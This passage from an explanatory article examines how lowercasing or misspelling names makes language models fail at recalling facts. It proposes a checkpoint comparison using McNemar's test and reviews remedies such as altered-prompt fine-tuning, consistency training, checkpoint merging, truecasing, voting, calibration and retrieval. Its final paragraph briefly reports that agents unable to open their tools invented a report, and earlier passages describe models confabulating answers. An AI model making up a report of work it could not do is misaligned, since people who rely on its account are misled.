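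The checkpoints would answer the same questions about people who don't appear in the fine-tuning data, once with the name in normal casing and once in lowercase. The rest of the question, the chat template and the software would stay the same, with uncompressed weights and greedy decoding. Graders would mark each reply as correct, abstaining or confabulated without knowing which checkpoint or casing had produced it, and would ignore missing capitals in the reply. Repeating the questions with normal casing would measure run-to-run variation, and adding an extra space before the name would show whether lowercasing does more harm than another small change.

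The main comparison would use only the questions that both checkpoints answer correctly with normal casing, so that every wrong answer after lowercasing is a change from a correct one. In an invented example with 500 such questions, the early checkpoint gets 20 wrong when the names are lowercased and the late one gets 45 wrong, including 10 that both get wrong.

| | Late checkpoint still correct | Late checkpoint no longer correct | Total |
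|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint still correct | 445 | 35 | 480 |
| Early checkpoint no longer correct | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The 445 questions that both checkpoints still get right, and the 10 that both lose, don't help to tell them apart. The evidence comes from the 45 questions on which they differ. If the checkpoints were equally sensitive to casing, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about half would go against the late checkpoint. Instead, 35 do and 10 go the other way. McNemar's test gives

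χ² = (35 − 10)² / (35 + 10) = 625 / 45 ≈ 13.9

A value this high would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 such experiments, so the late checkpoint is more sensitive than the early one. But the flip rate rises only from 4% to 9%, so the late checkpoint still answers 91% of the lowercased questions correctly.

The grades would also show what the model does when recall fails, which a flip rate doesn't measure. If the early checkpoint mostly abstained on its 20 lost questions and the late one mostly confabulated on its 45, longer training would have changed that behavior as well as how often recall fails. Researchers would have to repeat the fine-tuning several times, preferably with more than one base model, because McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training.

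### The evidence in a single flip

Suppose that the invented flip rates were correct for some model, and that a user sees it flip on one question that it answers correctly in normal casing. The flip changes the odds that the model is overfit as follows:

new odds = old odds × (9% / 4%) = old odds × 2.25

A user who initially thought the model was 50% likely to be overfit should now raise that to 69%, and one who started at 10% should raise it to only 20%. Even with these invented rates, a single flip is only weak evidence of overfitting.

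Testing more questions would help. If nine out of 100 answers flipped, the evidence would favour overfitting by about 11 to 1, provided the questions were independent and the user hadn't chosen them because they looked likely to fail. But the calculation requires the flip rates of an overfit and a well-fitted version of the same model. Users of a commercial chat model can't measure these rates, because its developer doesn't normally release earlier checkpoints.

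If the flip recurs every time the user repeats both questions, it shows that the model's answer to this question depends on casing, at least with these settings. It also shows that the fact isn't missing from the model altogether, since the model can produce the right answer. If the wrong reply names an invented character, the model fails on this question by making up an answer when it could have said it didn't know.

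## What makes a model less sensitive to casing and typos?

A remedy can stop an answer from changing without making it right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about people, once with capitalised names and once with lowercase ones. It gets 70 right both times, 10 right only with capitals, 2 right only in lowercase and 18 wrong both times, so its flip rate is 12%. A remedy would cut the flip rate to zero if it made the model answer all 12 unstable questions correctly in both casings, or wrongly in both. Accuracy on the lowercased questions would rise from 72% to 82% in the first case and fall to 70% in the second. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on the altered questions as well as consistency.

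Developers can change how they train a model or which version of it they release. Both developers and users can clean up the prompt or combine several answers. None of the experiments below lowercased only a person's name, but two changed casing in other ways.

### Fine-tuning on altered prompts

The most direct remedy is to add typos and odd casing to the prompts in the fine-tuning data while leaving the target replies clean. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* on five code-writing models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They count six models because they ran one at two levels of numerical precision.

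They fine-tuned each model on 30,087 programming instructions with solutions, after altering the instructions in nine ways. Three changed characters (random typos, swapped letters and changed casing), three changed words (for example, substituting synonyms), and three changed whole sentences (for example, putting them in the past tense). For comparison, they tested the base models and copies fine-tuned on the unaltered instructions. The table gives averages over the six models on HumanEval, the set of programming problems.

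| | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, normal prompts | 26.1% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Problems solved, altered prompts | 6.2% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Relative loss | 78.2% | 12.8% | 8.2% |

The relative loss, which is the drop in score divided by the score on normal prompts, makes training on altered prompts look more useful than it was. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on altered prompts by 20 points. Altering the training prompts raised it by only another half a point and lowered the score on normal prompts by a full point. The gap between the two scores shrank from 4.6 points to 3.1, but about two-thirds of that reduction came from the lower score on normal prompts. The same change raised CodeLlama 7B's score on altered problems from 25.4% to 29.3%, but lowered the score of DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six models,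 from 45.2% to 42.4%.

The base models seem to have done so badly mainly because of something other than spelling, perhaps the layout of the altered prompts. StarCoderBase-1B fell from 15.3% to 2.3% with character changes, but it also fell to 3.4% with sentence changes, which leave the spelling intact.

Liu and colleagues report that robustness improved most on character-level changes. Their effect size, which mostly reflects how consistently the relative loss fell across 24 comparisons, was 0.69 for character changes, 0.46 for word changes and 0.40 for sentence changes. (Their p-value for character changes, 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, is impossible with 24 pairs. The effect size implies about 0.0007.) When they grouped the results by training data instead, training on character changes (0.64) did about as well as training on a mixture of all nine changes (0.65).

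They also tested casing separately, on StarCoderBase-1B. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test prompts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained on typos | Trained on swapped letters | Trained on changed casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21.3 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Typos | 17.5 | 16.8 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Swapped letters | 18.7 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Changed casing | 14.8 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

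Training on prompts with changed casing raised the score on such prompts by 1.5 points and lowered it on normal prompts by 1.7. Training on swapped letters helped with casing just as much, so the benefit wasn't specific to training on casing. On prompts with typos or swapped letters, ordinary fine-tuning gave the best score. These differences are small and come from one small model tested on 161 problems, so they are weak evidence that training on altered prompts fixes sensitivity to casing.

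Liu and colleagues found the best balance when 50% to 70% of the training examples were altered. Doubling the training set to about 60,000 examples reduced the relative loss by another 25% to 35% in four of the six models, but tripling it brought little further benefit. Altering the prompts costs almost nothing, so the main expense is fine-tuning.

### Training a model to give the same answer

Consistency training shows the model two versions of a question and penalises it for treating them differently. One method, PPCL, minimises

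loss = λ₁ × error(original wording) + λ₂ × error(other wording) + λ₃ × JSD

Here the λs are weights that the developer chooses, and JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for the two wordings. JSD is zero whenever the probabilities are identical, even if the model names the same invented character for "Marin Hinkle" and "marin hinkle". Only the two error terms favour the correct answer, and only for questions in the training data.

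In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared PPCL with simpler training on four Llama and Qwen base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of tasks, each worded in several ways. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the reference answer.

Simply training on several wordings helped the small models a lot. It worked best when each batch (the group of examples used for one update) had a single wording. With the worst wording, Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 0.210 to 0.363, and Qwen3 0.6B's rose from 0.308 to 0.449. These are gains in correctness, not just consistency. But several of the methods that trained on multiple wordings lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score with the worst wording.

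PPCL usually did no better than this simple approach, and neither did CoIN, which trains the model's internal vectors for equivalent prompts to resemble each other. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording remained 40% to 57% of performance. In the Llama models, PPCL produced the closest probabilities on held-out questions from the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. There, for Llama 3.2 1B, PPCL was the least consistent of the methods that used several wordings. The researchers didn't tune the extra terms separately for every model, so better settings might narrow the difference.

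Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, looks for the problem in the training updates. Each wording of a prompt pushes each parameter up or down. For 57% of the parameters in training, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh instead finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the pushes in that direction. If three wordings push by +3, +2 and −2, ordinary averaging gives +1, while this method gives +2.5.

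When Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters, this nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual questions, but overall accuracy fell slightly. The method also needs a separate calculation for each wording at every update. Like the comparison of PPCL and CoIN, this study tested different wordings of a task, not misspelled or lowercased names.

### Choosing and merging checkpoints

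A developer who chooses a checkpoint by accuracy alone can end up with an over-memorised one. Ruan and colleagues compared checkpoints chosen by validation accuracy and by perplexity. With LoRA, the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy came from epoch 9 and scored 53.0% on tests similar to the training data and 67.9% on less similar ones. The checkpoint with the lowest perplexity came from epoch 2 and scored 51.7% on the similar tests and 70.6% on the less similar ones.

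Perplexity alone isn't a reliable guide either. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, selecting by perplexity again led to epoch 2, which was about three points worse on the similar tests and no better on the others. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, then choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity stays within a set range. This adds very little work, because the developer only has to compute perplexity on some held-out answers.

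They also tried merging an early checkpoint with a late one:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + ½ × (Δ₃ + Δ₁₀)

θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and Δ₃ and Δ₁₀ are the changes that fine-tuning had made by epochs 3 and 10. The result is just the average of the two checkpoints, so it needs no further training.

Their other remedy, memorisation-aware reweighting, changes the training error to

loss = Σ (1 − p(t)) × (−log p(t))

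where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token t. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the second factor. The first gives a token that the model already predicts with 95% probability a weight of 0.05, and one that it predicts with 20% probability a weight of 0.8. Training therefore puts less effort into tokens that the model has already memorised. After ten epochs, perplexity was less than half as high as with ordinary fine-tuning.

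| Model | GSM8K (%) | Six less similar tests (%) | The same without the MMLU questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 3 | 75.6 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Epoch 10 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 67.4 |
| Epochs 3 and 10 merged | 78.5 | 61.4 | 70.0 |
| Reweighted, epoch 10 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Reweighted, epochs 3 and 10 merged | 77.1 | 62.5 | 70.3 |

The last column leaves out the MMLU questions, which are a doubtful test because every model scored below chance on them. Without them, merging still improves the score by 1.4 points over epoch 3.

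Both remedies made the models more accurate, but Ruan and colleagues measured only accuracy and the variety of the answers. They did not test the remedies on altered prompts, so any reduction in brittleness is an inference. The reduction would probably be small, because the over-memorised checkpoint was only 1.7 points worse on the problems with added openings.

### Restoring capitals and correcting spelling

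Software can also repair the prompt before the model reads it. Restoring the usual capitals is called truecasing. A simple truecaser counts how often each form of a word appears in a large collection of edited text and substitutes the most common one, so "hinkle" becomes "Hinkle". Better truecasers also use the neighbouring words. If the model answers correctly when the name is capitalised, restoring the capitals brings back the correct answer.

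Truecasing probably gives chat models only a small gain on average. Lowercasing whole prompts lowered the scores of the models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested by at most 1.7 points, and truecasing can't recover more than that. Gains should be larger on questions that depend on one uncommon name. For older software that identified names, *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* found that training on a mixture of normal and lowercased text worked better than truecasing.

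A truecaser can also change the meaning of a prompt. "How much does apple cost?" could be about fruit or shares, and choosing one capitalization removes that ambiguity from the prompt. In the programming language Python, "True" is a value and "true" normally causes an error. Some usernames and passwords are case-sensitive. The writer bell hooks deliberately used a lowercase name. The units mW and MW differ by a factor of a billion.

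Spelling correction has similar risks, especially with names. A program that prefers common words might change "hinkle" to "tinkle", leaving the model no way to find the actress. In the hobbyist's question about a cow's "utor", a corrector would have to choose between "udder" and "uterus", whereas the strongest models mentioned both. It is safer to leave the prompt unchanged and add the likely correction beside it, or to ask the user which meaning they intended. The program should also skip code, usernames and quoted text.

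A language model can also do the rewriting, though this takes an extra call. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o freely reword test questions, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 43.5% to 46.7%. They suggest that the rewording may have standardised the language. But GPT-5's score fell from 74.0% to 69.4%, and the original questions were spelt correctly, so this is weak evidence that rewriting would repair a misspelled prompt.

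### Voting and calibration

Software can ask a question in several ways and take the most common answer, instead of trying to find the best wording. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested this mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 400 questions from each of six tests. The model wrote two to six rewordings of each question, then answered each rewording separately.

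Voting over rewordings raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.7. Voting over repeated answers to the same wording gained 0.9 points, so about half of the improvement came from having more answers. Voting over copies with typos gained about 1.2 points. Answers disagreed more often with typos (on 37.8% of questions) than with rewordings (27.4%), but more of the added disagreement consisted of errors.

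These gains are modest for two to six times the compute, and they nearly disappear in stronger models. On a multilingual version of MMLU, voting over rewordings added 2.75 points for Haiku but only 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is one question in 400. Voting over copies with typos lowered Opus's score by 1.25 points.

Voting can also make a wrong answer more stable. If a model is right with probability p on each of three independent wordings, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority is right with probability

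p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model answers each of three rewordings correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the majority answer is right 64.8% of the time when p is 60% but only 35.2% when p is 40%. Voting tolerates more errors on open questions, because the model may invent a different character each time, which splits the wrong votes. But if every rewording contains "marin hinkle", the lowercase name can cause the same error in all three answers, so at least some rewordings should use "Marin Hinkle".

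Voting probably helps over-memorised models less, because their answers vary less. Ruan and colleagues sampled several answers to each arithmetic problem and had another model pick the best. With three or more answers per problem, the epoch 3 checkpoint beat the epoch 10 checkpoint.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to reduce sensitivity to formatting, using eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 tasks, each with a fixed list of possible answers. The study changed the format around each question, including the casing of labels such as "Question" and "QUESTION", but not the question itself. Its main measure was the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

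The most effective remedy was batch calibration. Suppose a format makes a model lean towards "positive" for every review. Calibration estimates this lean from a batch of reviews and subtracts it from each answer's score. It raised average accuracy in all eight models and significantly reduced the spread in six, so it corrected answers as well as making them more consistent. It also adds almost no computation. But it did worse when 90% of the examples belonged to one class, because it subtracted a lean that was justified. It also can't help with the sitcom question, which has no fixed list of answers.

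Averaging the model's probabilities over several formats reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. It also takes more compute with each added format. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy the most, but it reduced the spread in only one model and increased it in another. Adding a consistency term gave worse results than fine-tuning on varied formats alone. This fits the findings on code models, where fine-tuning mattered far more than altering the training prompts.

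How the researchers obtained the model's answer also had a large effect. The standard deviation across formats was about 16 points when Gemma 2 9B wrote its answers under greedy decoding, but about 1.5 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers instead. Written answers had to match the reference exactly, so part of the larger variation may be due to scoring.

### Longer reasoning and looking the fact up

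Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning barely reduced brittleness. Typos, deleted function words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. Reasoning did make the model more accurate overall, correcting 3,413 wrong answers across 83,870 questions while making 1,454 correct ones wrong, but users pay for the extra tokens it generates.

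The surface changes also seem to have made the reasoning slightly worse. GPT-5 rated its quality about two points lower out of 100 when the prompt was altered. It also gave higher ratings to reasoning that led to correct answers, but this link is hard to interpret. The researchers showed GPT-5 the correct answer along with the reasoning, which could have influenced its ratings even though they told it to ignore correctness.

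A search program can find a page about the actress and add it to the prompt, so the model reads the role from the text instead of recalling it. Many search programs ignore casing, so a lowercase name can still lead to the page, which will normally contain the capitalised name. Even a lowercase page should do little harm, since lowercasing the SQuADv2 passages barely changed the models' scores.

Unlike voting or consistency training, a search can supply a fact that the model never learned. But it takes extra time and can return a page about the wrong person, particularly if the name is misspelled. If the search finds no page, the software should include that result in the model's input and instruct it to abstain, because agents that couldn't open their tools invented a report.
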